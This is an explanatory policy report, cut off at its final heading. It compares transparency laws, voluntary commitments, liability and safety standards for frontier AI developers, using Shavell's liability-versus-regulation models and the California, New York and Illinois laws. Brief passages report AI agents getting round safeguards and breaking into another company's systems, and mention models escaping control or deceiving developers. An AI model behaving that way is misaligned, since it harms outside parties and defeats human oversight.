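# Transparency rules, voluntary commitments, liability and safety standards for AI developers: how the policy instruments compare

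## The problem and the instruments

Frontier AI regulation means the laws, agreements and incentives through which governments try to limit serious risks from the most capable AI systems. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power they use in training, their revenue, or both.

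Lawmakers have large harms in mind. California's 2025 statute sets the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, which gives new biological weapon designs and attacks on power grids as examples. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study for the state's governor, that experts disagree about how probable such events are. The argument for government action does not depend on settling that disagreement, because it starts from the observation that a developer left to itself has reasons to take more risk than the public would accept, and that the public is badly placed to notice.

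### Why developers may take too much risk

In economics, a negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the fishermen downstream of a factory that dumps waste in a river. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper whose two dozen authors included OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, applied the term to AI and concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public well enough. In a small example from 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got round their safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. OpenAI does not automatically have to pay for any losses the break-in caused Hugging Face.

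A developer can reject a safeguard that society should want without anyone in the company being reckless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extra safeguard costs the developer $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $100 million to society. But if the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, adopting it is worth $10 million to the company, which would lose $40 million overall.

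Developers do bear part of the cost of an accident, because it drives away customers and invites lawsuits. The technology also benefits outsiders, for instance in medicine, and a policy that simply held it back would lose some of those benefits. Anderljung and colleagues wanted government intervention but still warned against stifling innovation.

Governments also know far less than the companies do about the systems they would be regulating. A frontier developer holds the results of its own tests, the record of what went wrong in training, and models that nobody outside has used. Bommasani and colleagues described "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the gaps. In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups complained to Senate leaders, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that companies had not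 been fully open about unreleased models slipping out of control. The signatories were lobbying for binding rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), is much more willing to let companies design their own safeguards, but it also starts from the fact that they hold much of the technical expertise.

Dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and even its developer may fail to detect them, a problem central to Anderljung and colleagues' argument. A reporting duty can give a government only what the company already knows, so somebody also has to make the developer look for such capabilities, or look on its behalf. Lawmakers also face what Ziosi calls an evidence dilemma, because writing rules too early may entrench the wrong measures and writing them too late leaves people exposed.

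Competition makes all of this worse. A developer that holds a model back for two months of further tests loses customers and perhaps investors, and the public gains little if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime. Buyers cannot easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, so the careful one cannot charge more for the extra care. Every company might prefer that they all slow down and still have no reason to slow down first.

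Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, addressed this point in a statement on the New York State Assembly's site (2026). They criticised the companies' "rush to build" and said that coordinated pacing of development was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe. This suggests a modest view of what their own laws can do. Governments face similar competitive pressure from one another. Newsday reported that President Trump postponed a ceremony for an AI oversight order in May 2026 because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. He then signed an order that left participation voluntary.

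### The instruments

A disclosure rule legally requires a company to publish information or report it to the state, but does not require it to reach any given level of safety. Under nutrition labeling rules, for example, a cereal maker must print the sugar content on the box but may use as much sugar as it likes. An AI developer might have to disclose an accident or its safety framework, the document that sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them.

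Governments can instead reward the behaviour they want. For example, homeowners may get a tax credit for insulating their attics without being legally required to do so. In AI policy, the reward may be a safe harbour, which gives a company legal protection, such as reduced liability, if it meets stated conditions.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. One example is a drinks maker's pledge not to advertise on children's television. The company has an incentive to keep its promise because breaking it could damage its reputation and prompt lawmakers to step in.

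Under joint testing, a developer lets government experts examine a model, usually before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, has joint testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The tests give the government information about a model, but a testing agreement alone doesn't necessarily give it the power to stop a release.

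Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. For example, if a boiler explodes and injures a tenant, the tenant can sue the manufacturer for damages. Under negligence, the tenant has to show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Lawmakers rely on the prospect of paying damages to make the company careful, instead of having an official tell it beforehand how to build boilers.

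Safety standards apply before anyone is harmed, and building codes contain the two most familiar kinds. A prescriptive standard requires a specific measure, such as a handrail on every staircase. A performance standard requires a result, such as a wall that holds back fire for an hour, and lets the builder choose the materials. A third kind, the management-based rule, requires a company to analyse its risks, write a plan to control them and follow that plan. Food factories commonly work under such a rule. The owner has to find the points where contamination could get in, and an inspector checks the plan and the records rather than prescribing the equipment.

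In an independent audit, an outside body with access to non-public information checks a developer's safety practices. Such an audit can accompany almost any of these instruments, as accountants' audits accompany a company's published accounts.

The word "transparency" is confusing here because it names a goal that several of these instruments serve. A developer could publish the same safety framework on its own initiative, to qualify for a safe harbour, or because a statute requires it, as in California.

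Even a compulsory disclosure rule is not a safety standard, because it can oblige a company to reveal how much risk it accepts without limiting that risk. California's SB 53 goes further than a food label because, according to Brookings, a large developer must implement its plan as well as publish it. This gives the law a management-based element. But the company designs the plan, and it can follow a weak plan faithfully without meeting a level of safety chosen by the government.

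### Binding or voluntary, information or conduct

Debate about AI rules often confuses two questions. The first is whether a duty is binding, meaning that ignoring it has legal consequences. The second is whether it concerns information (what a developer must reveal) or conduct (what a developer must do or not do). Either kind of duty can be binding or voluntary, which gives four combinations.

| | Information | Conduct |
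|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Disclosure rules; compulsory incident reports; compulsory audits with published results | Prescriptive, performance and management-based standards; liability for harm |
| **Not binding** | Voluntary publication; joint testing by agreement; rewards for openness | Voluntary safety commitments; rewards for meeting a safety standard |

American policy in 2026 includes an example for each cell. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly impose binding duties about information. The order that Trump signed in June, which offers federal vetting of a model for up to a month before release, is voluntary and concerns information. The White House accord of September, in which six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, is voluntary and largely about conduct. Binding duties about conduct are still only proposals. Senators were debating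 a "duty of care" in September, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

A few placements in the table are rougher than they look. Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm but doesn't forbid any conduct, so a developer may decide to go ahead and pay. Rewards bind nobody at the start, but a company that has claimed one may lose it by breaking the conditions. The senators' duty of care would work partly by requiring companies to provide information, as most conduct rules must, because officials can't enforce a standard without some way to check whether a company has met it.

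In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues treated setting safety standards, giving regulators a view into development through reporting, and enforcing compliance as separate building blocks. Standards are only advice if no one enforces them, and a regulator that receives reports but has no standards to apply is well informed but can enforce only the reporting requirement.

The campaign groups' letter shows how easily the two questions are confused. Its signatories argued that voluntary transparency would fall short unless Congress paired it with binding standards. On the grid, that is a diagonal move from voluntary disclosure to legally required conduct. They also asked for mandatory independent audits, which would make the information binding too. Someone who agrees that voluntary transparency has failed could conclude either that disclosure should be compulsory or that companies need firm duties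 of conduct, and the two conclusions need different evidence. The opposite confusion is just as common. A promise to hire auditors by a fixed date sounds like a rule, but it is still voluntary if companies make it under a voluntary accord.

### Events from 2024 to December 2026

- **September 2024.** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Wiener that included a controversial requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Newsom then commissioned the study that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025.
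- **September 2025.** Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same senator.
- **December 2025.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which, as CSIS notes, also takes a much lighter approach than SB 1047.
- **2026.** Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from October, covers all three state laws.
- **July 2026.** Six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).
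- **September 2026.** Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a federal department for AI, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported. A week later Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the voluntary accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, covered the next day.
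- **November 2026.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a further bill, the SAFE AI Act, with the text still to come. They announced it in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). On the same day Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a summary of an updated version, according to Targeted News Service.
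- **December 2026.** The accord's signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported. The federal bills remained pending, and their sponsors disagreed about preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace the three state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), whereas Jacobs and her co-sponsors would let states go further than the federal minimum.

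## When liability beats regulation, and when it does not

Economists have compared liability and safety standards especially closely. The standard analysis comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, who circulated two companion papers in 1983 and published both in 1984. Shavell wrote about accidents in general, from falling trees to nuclear plants, and used "regulation" to mean a safety standard that a firm must meet before it may operate.

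### Shavell's four determinants

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each instrument costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when the person who creates a risk also understands it best. The companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in the backyard. The owner can see how close the neighbour's garage is, and no agency could write a useful rule about that particular tree. Liability leaves the decision to the owner and makes them pay for getting it wrong. An agency may do better where the right precaution is easy to establish, as with pasteurising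 milk, or where assessing the danger takes medical or ecological expertise.

Liability also works only if the injurer can pay and a victim will sue. A hotel fire or dam collapse can cause more damage than the owner can pay for. Even a rich firm faces little risk of paying damages if nobody can tell whether a cancer came from the workplace or from natural causes, or if the harm is spread across so many people that no single victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile.

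Liability has an advantage in running costs because courts examine a firm's precautions only after something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, illustrated this with restaurants where a $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of damage. Each check for sprinklers costs $500. An inspector has to check every restaurant, whereas a court has to check only the 1% that catch fire despite their sprinklers, which averages $5 per restaurant. Random inspections narrow the gap but don't close it. But lawsuits are expensive once they begin. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, cited estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

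For frontier AI, these determinants favour different instruments. Developers know more about their models than any government does, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns, and the harm could be hard to trace. If someone uses several companies' models over many months to plan an attack, a court may struggle to say which one made the attack possible. Both problems favour regulation. Running costs probably matter least, since a regulator would have only a handful of developers to inspect.

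### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off between knowledge and the threat of a lawsuit. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $60 million and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point. Half of developers have models that would cause $10 billion of harm in an accident, and the other half have models that would cause $4 billion.

For a high-harm developer, the precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm (1% of $10 billion), so society gains $40 million after the precaution's $60 million cost. For a low-harm developer, it prevents only $40 million, so society loses $20 million. The best outcome is for only high-harm developers to take the precaution, which gives society a net gain of $40 million for each pair of one high-harm and one low-harm developer.

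A regulator that can't tell the two kinds of developer apart has to require the precaution of everyone or no one. Requiring it of everyone gains $40 million on one developer and wastes $20 million on the other, for a net gain of $20 million per pair. That is half the $40 million per pair that would be gained if only the first kind of developer took the precaution.

Under strict liability, each developer compares the precaution's $60 million cost with the damages it expects to avoid. If developers were certain to pay for any accident, a high-harm developer would take the precaution because it would save $100 million in damages, while a low-harm developer would decline because it would save only $40 million. Both decisions are right, and the regulator doesn't need to know how much harm either developer could cause.

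But developers may not have to pay after an accident. If the chance that they will is 70%, the precaution saves a high-harm developer $70 million in expected damages, which is still enough to justify taking it. At 50%, it saves $50 million, and the developer does not take it. Liability achieves the full $40 million per pair when the chance is above 60%, but nothing when it is below, and then the crude rule that applies to everyone is better.

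Disclosure can improve both instruments. If developers have to reveal what their models can do, the regulator can require the precaution of high-harm developers only, which raises its gain from $20 million to $40 million. But if the regulator has the same chance of classifying each developer correctly, that chance must exceed two-thirds before sorting developers beats treating them all alike, because each high-harm developer it misclassifies costs society $40 million. Developers also have a motive to look harmless, because it saves them $60 million.

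Disclosure helps liability work by giving victims evidence. In this example, if published test results and incident reports raise the chance of a successful suit from 50% to 70%, high-harm developers start taking the precaution and the gain rises from zero to $40 million. An increase from 10% to 30% would change nothing. But a developer that expects its test results to be used in court may have a reason to run fewer tests, unless the law requires them.

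### Using both together

Real precautions are rarely all or nothing, and the case for combining the instruments depends on this. In Shavell's model, a firm can spend any amount *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*, which differs from firm to firm. Society wants each firm to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x + p(x) × h*

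A firm that faces only liability minimises something smaller:

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that someone sues and *y* is the firm's assets. *min(h, y)* is the lesser of the harm and the firm's assets, because a firm can't pay out more than it has. Unless a suit is certain and the firm could pay in full, it takes too little care. More dangerous firms still take more care than less dangerous ones, but care stops rising once the harm reaches the value of the firm's assets.

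The regulator in the model knows how harm varies across the industry but not how much harm any particular firm poses, so it sets one standard for all firms. If the standard is the only instrument, the best choice is the level of care that suits a firm posing average harm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

When a safety standard and liability both apply, each firm takes as much care as the standard requires or as the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. Shavell proved that the best standard is then the same as it would be without liability or lower. This is because relaxing a standard that stands alone leads every firm to spend less on safety, including the most dangerous. When liability also applies, the dangerous firms keep spending because they fear being sued. The firms that cut back are mostly the safer ones, which the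 standard had forced to spend too much.

In Shavell's numerical example, harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard, used alone, requires $86.12 of care. The effect of adding liability depends on how strong the threat of being held liable is.

| Firms' assets | Chance of a suit | Better instrument if used alone | Best standard when liability also applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
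| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the $80,000 case, the standard affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and the rest choose to exceed it. In the $60,000 case, the threat of a suit is so weak that no firm does more than the standard requires. In general, using both liability and a standard is best when the threat of liability is imperfect but still substantial. Liability alone is enough if firms are certain to be sued and can pay in full, but it adds nothing to the standard if the threat is very weak.

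The example of the $60 million precaution can't show any gain from combining liability with regulation, because each developer can only take the precaution or not. If liability works, requiring the precaution of everyone only makes low-harm developers waste money, and if liability fails, it adds nothing to the requirement. In Shavell's model, the gain comes from firms that take somewhat more precaution than the required minimum.

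Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, pointed out that Shavell's result depends on firms escaping some lawsuits or being unable to pay. They found another reason to combine the instruments, which applies even to rich firms that victims always sue. Under negligence, a firm has to guess what a court will count as reasonable care, and nobody knows this in advance for a new technology such as genetic engineering, the example they used.

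This uncertainty can lead a firm to spend less on care than is best for society, because it may escape liability anyway, or to spend more, because extra care improves its chances in court. When the uncertainty is very wide, a little extra care hardly changes the odds of winning, so the firm tends to spend too little. A minimum standard can correct that, and the best minimum is again lower than it would be without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, showed that the argument needed one further, mild premise.

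All this counts against treating compliance with a standard as a complete defence in court. If meeting the standard wiped out liability, no firm would have a legal reason to exceed it, and regulators would have to raise the standard back to the level that would suit it without liability. Shavell also argued that an inspector who must check everybody can look at only a few things, whereas a court examining one accident can look at many. A firm might therefore pass every inspection and still have been careless about something the rules never covered. The same objection applies to a safe harbour that gives AI developers full immunity for meeting a short list of conditions.

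### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability's most important weakness for frontier AI is the limit on what a company can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility that owns $100 million and is thinking of building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Because the utility can't lose more than its $100 million, it may build a plant that society would be better off without, and then spend too little on making it safe.

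Suppose a catastrophic AI accident would cause $1 trillion of harm, the developer has assets of $50 billion, and a precaution would cut the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society. Under strict liability it is worth at most $50 million to the developer, even if a lawsuit were certain to succeed. The developer will therefore turn down any precaution that costs between $50 million and $1 billion, although each would be worth more to society than it costs.

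Better evidence can't fix this, because even if disclosure raises the chance of a successful suit to 100%, the precaution is still worth only $50 million to the company. Losing customers and reputation adds no further pressure once the company stands to lose everything, because its owners can't lose more than their stake. A large company with many other businesses has more to lose than a start-up and so has a stronger reason to be careful, but the damages from a big enough accident would exceed its assets too.

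Negligence does somewhat better here, as Shavell also showed, because a company that takes enough care escapes liability entirely. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of the accident from 0.5% to 0.4%. Under strict liability, the developer is still liable if the accident happens, so the precaution saves it only 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million. Under negligence, if courts regard the precaution as part of reasonable care, taking it removes the whole 0.5% chance of losing $50 billion. The precaution is then worth $250 million to the developer, five times as much as under strict liability but still only a quarter of its value to society. The gap would close only if the accident had a 2% chance of happening without the precaution.

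*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, showed that this advantage can reverse when care costs money, as many AI precautions do. Shavell had treated care as effort that leaves the firm's assets untouched. Negligence also does little about decisions that courts can't easily judge, such as Shavell's example of research and development. A developer that takes all the care a court would expect pays nothing for the harm that still happens, so it can ignore that harm when deciding whether to train a more powerful model.

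A safety standard doesn't depend on the developer's assets. Suppose the precaution against the trillion-dollar accident costs $60 million, as in the earlier example. Under strict liability the developer would refuse it, since it would gain at most $50 million. Because the potential harm is so large, a regulator that knows very little can still do good by requiring the precaution. If the rule applies to every developer, its expected benefit exceeds its cost as long as more than 6% of them could cause such an accident. If the regulator is unsure whether the precaution works, a chance of just over 6% that it does is enough to justify requiring it.

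This calculation doesn't justify every requirement, because somebody has to estimate both the trillion-dollar figure and the 0.1-point reduction. A useless precaution could also displace a useful one if a developer moves its best safety staff onto the official requirement. And a developer that complies with a standard is usually free to expand. Shavell noted that a regulated firm, unlike one that has to pay for all the harm it causes, never has to weigh the remaining risk against its profits.

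Shavell also discussed ways to strengthen liability, including compulsory insurance, liability for parent companies and prison sentences for the people responsible. All have drawbacks. For instance, Shavell (2005) acknowledged in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they operate can shut out firms whose activities would be worthwhile.

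### Assumptions that fit frontier AI badly

The basic model assumes that each firm knows how much harm it could cause and how much a precaution would reduce the risk. That assumption is reasonable for a trucking company with decades of accident records, but much less so for an AI developer, which has no record of catastrophes to learn from and may not have noticed a dangerous capability in its own system.

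A developer that underestimates the risk underinvests in precautions even if it is certain to pay for any accident. In the first worked example, a high-harm developer thinks the precaution cuts the risk by half a percentage point, when it actually cuts it by a full point. The developer therefore values the precaution at only $50 million and turns it down.

Shavell extended the model to a similar case, in which only the regulator can see part of the potential harm and firms have to guess it. In an example where firms guess $10,000, the best standard alongside liability is $70 if they are right and $81 if the hidden harm is $20,000. If there is no hidden harm, the firms are already too cautious and the best standard is zero. So a standard is most useful when the regulator knows that firms underestimate the hidden harm.

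Developers of frontier AI may well be too optimistic about its risks, but governments seldom know better. A government might know more about a particular danger, such as how hard it is to build a certain weapon, and could then set a standard or share what it knows with developers. On many other questions neither side has the answer, so liability loses much of the advantage it gets from relying on developers' knowledge, and regulation doesn't gain a similar one. Testing is valuable in these cases because it provides information that neither side had.

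The model also assumes that one firm's precautions have no effect on its rivals. Competition between AI developers changes the result. Suppose the $60 million precaution delays a release, and a high-harm developer that delays alone loses another $50 million of business to competitors. The precaution now costs the developer $110 million. It saves at most $100 million in damages, even if the developer would certainly have to pay for any harm, so the developer doesn't take it. The precaution is still worth taking for society, because most of the lost business just moves to another company.

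A standard can solve this problem because it applies to all the competitors. If everyone has to delay, nobody loses customers by delaying, and the cost falls back to $60 million. This works only if the standard covers all the relevant competitors, including those in other countries. Liability has the same limitation, and it doesn't coordinate developers even within one country.

Finally, Shavell's model measures harm in money and assumes that damages could in principle make up for it, which isn't true when someone dies. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, studied accidents where compensation is only partial, as with a death, and where potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk. They found that negligence liability alone gives inefficient results and that the best policy may combine it with regulation.

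Irreversible harm also removes the chance to learn from mistakes. After an ordinary accident, a court works out what went wrong, and other firms adjust before the next one. This can take several accidents, which is tolerable when each is small. In the trillion-dollar case, the first lawsuit would come after the damage that the law was supposed to prevent. In a still worse case, there might be no working court to hear it. A developer that foresees this has no reason to fear liability, however large the damages on paper, so any legal pressure has to come before the accident.

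## What the transparency laws require

The first American laws to put legal pressure on frontier developers before an accident mostly require them to provide information. California's SB 53 was the first state bill on potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). New York and Illinois later copied most of its wording.

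### Who SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which means a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

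Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Spending doesn't count toward the threshold, so a start-up that had raised $3 billion and spent most of it on training would have only the lighter duties while it had little revenue.

The safety duties concern catastrophic risk, which is defined more narrowly than the phrase suggests. The fifty-person threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A million separate AI-assisted frauds of $2,000 each would total $2 billion, but no single incident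 would come near the threshold. A cyberattack that a human hacker directs step by step with a model's help also appears to fall outside the definition.

### What developers publish and what they file in confidence

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased models against theft. It must also cover the risk from models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

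Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic product information, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can include all this in its system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

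"Release" here means making a model available to anyone outside the company, so a developer can use a new model internally for months without publishing a report on it. During that time, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing.

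Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The statute does not specify anyone to whom they must show that version.

A developer of any size has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. The term roughly covers a catastrophe, physical harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model, or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual summary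 that names no companies.

Because the state keeps incident reports confidential, customers and investors can't react to them as they can to a weak public framework. A victim also can't simply request a report as evidence for a lawsuit, which was one of the ways disclosure could have strengthened liability.

### Who may blow the whistle

Most of this information comes from the companies, so SB 53 also protects employees who report them. The protections apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. It also may not use contracts to prevent such disclosures.

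Covered employees have fairly strong protection. If an employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, for instance, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates.

The objection is that the legislature narrowed eligibility for SB 53's whistleblower protections too far. An engineer who trains models may notice a danger before the safety team does, but must rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report violations of SB 53. However, SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can do something dangerous without violating it. The engineer may then have no protection for reporting a danger that a safety analyst could report under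 SB 53.

Lawmakers may have included the restriction to limit leaks of trade secrets. That seems a weak reason, because the act already protects only reports to officials and responsible people inside the company, and exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

### The penalty for breaking a promise

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models. A developer must describe its threshold for a dangerous capability and its approach to outside assessors, but it can set the threshold wherever it likes and doesn't have to hire any assessors. The act doesn't give the state power to stop a release.

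SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), it combined safety plans with a legal duty to take reasonable care against critical harms, and let the attorney general seek damages when a breach of its duties caused such a harm. In SB 53, due care appears only in the opening findings, as something on which "collective safety will depend in part".

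The act does regulate conduct in one respect. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to a missing document, an unreported incident or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under it if they don't.

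This arrangement gives a company a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework says that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, while a rival's framework says that it will use outside testing "where appropriate". Both skip the test to meet a deadline. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the public runs the same risk from each. The first company could reduce its legal risk by adopting similarly vague wording in next year's framework.

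The fine is too small to explain much behaviour. If keeping the promise meant a delay that cost $60 million, the developer would save $59 million by breaking it and paying the $1 million maximum for one violation. The attorney general would need to prove sixty violations for the fines to equal the cost of the delay, and the statute doesn't say how to count violations. Even for a company with annual revenue of just $500 million, one maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

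A public lawsuit over a broken safety promise would probably hurt the company more. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured person suing for negligence could try to use the breach as evidence of carelessness. But a company faces these risks only if it has promised something specific. Harsher consequences for a breach therefore give companies more reason to keep precise promises, but also more reason to avoid making them.

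The requirement to publish a justification within 30 days discourages a company from quietly weakening a framework it has already published. The obstacle is modest because the 30 days start when the change is made. A developer could drop the outside test on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish its explanation on 31 March. Nobody has to approve the explanation, and a company writing its first framework doesn't have to publish one, since it has no earlier promise to withdraw.

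### How New York and Illinois differ

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws use one core template. They share the thresholds for computing power and revenue, the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten subjects of the framework and the penalty for breaking it. New York's governor signed a negotiated replacement for the original RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that the final version left out the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowered the fines.

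The main differences in the enacted texts are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties a year later |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
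| **Usual reporting deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Registration** | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| **Independent audit** | None | None | Every year |
| **Whistleblower provisions** | Staff responsible for incident risk | None | The same staff, plus an amendment protecting any employee |

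The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject, while California's statute requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. If New York reads "in detail" strictly, a framework that promises outside testing "where appropriate" might not comply, and publishing a non-compliant framework is itself a violation.

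New York's office can also write rules, and it can consider requiring further reports or publications without a new statute. A large developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months, whereas in California it can set the schedule itself.

In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This registration requirement differs from safety licensing. The statement mainly covers the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and the act gives no power to reject one because a model is unsafe. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

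Illinois mainly adds an annual audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports on the developer's internal controls and any material departure from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

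The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's publication and framework duties, including the duty to follow its framework. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough. An audit can therefore expose a company that skipped a test it promised, but a company that promised little can still pass. Audits also make precise promises riskier to break, which gives companies another reason to avoid making them.

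Illinois largely closes the whistleblower gap, so the engineer who had to rely on California's general law would be better protected there. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. SB 315 adds protection for any employee who discloses a violation of the new AI act.

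Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The states' laws have a wider practical reach, because people anywhere can read a framework on a company's website.

### The case for starting with disclosure

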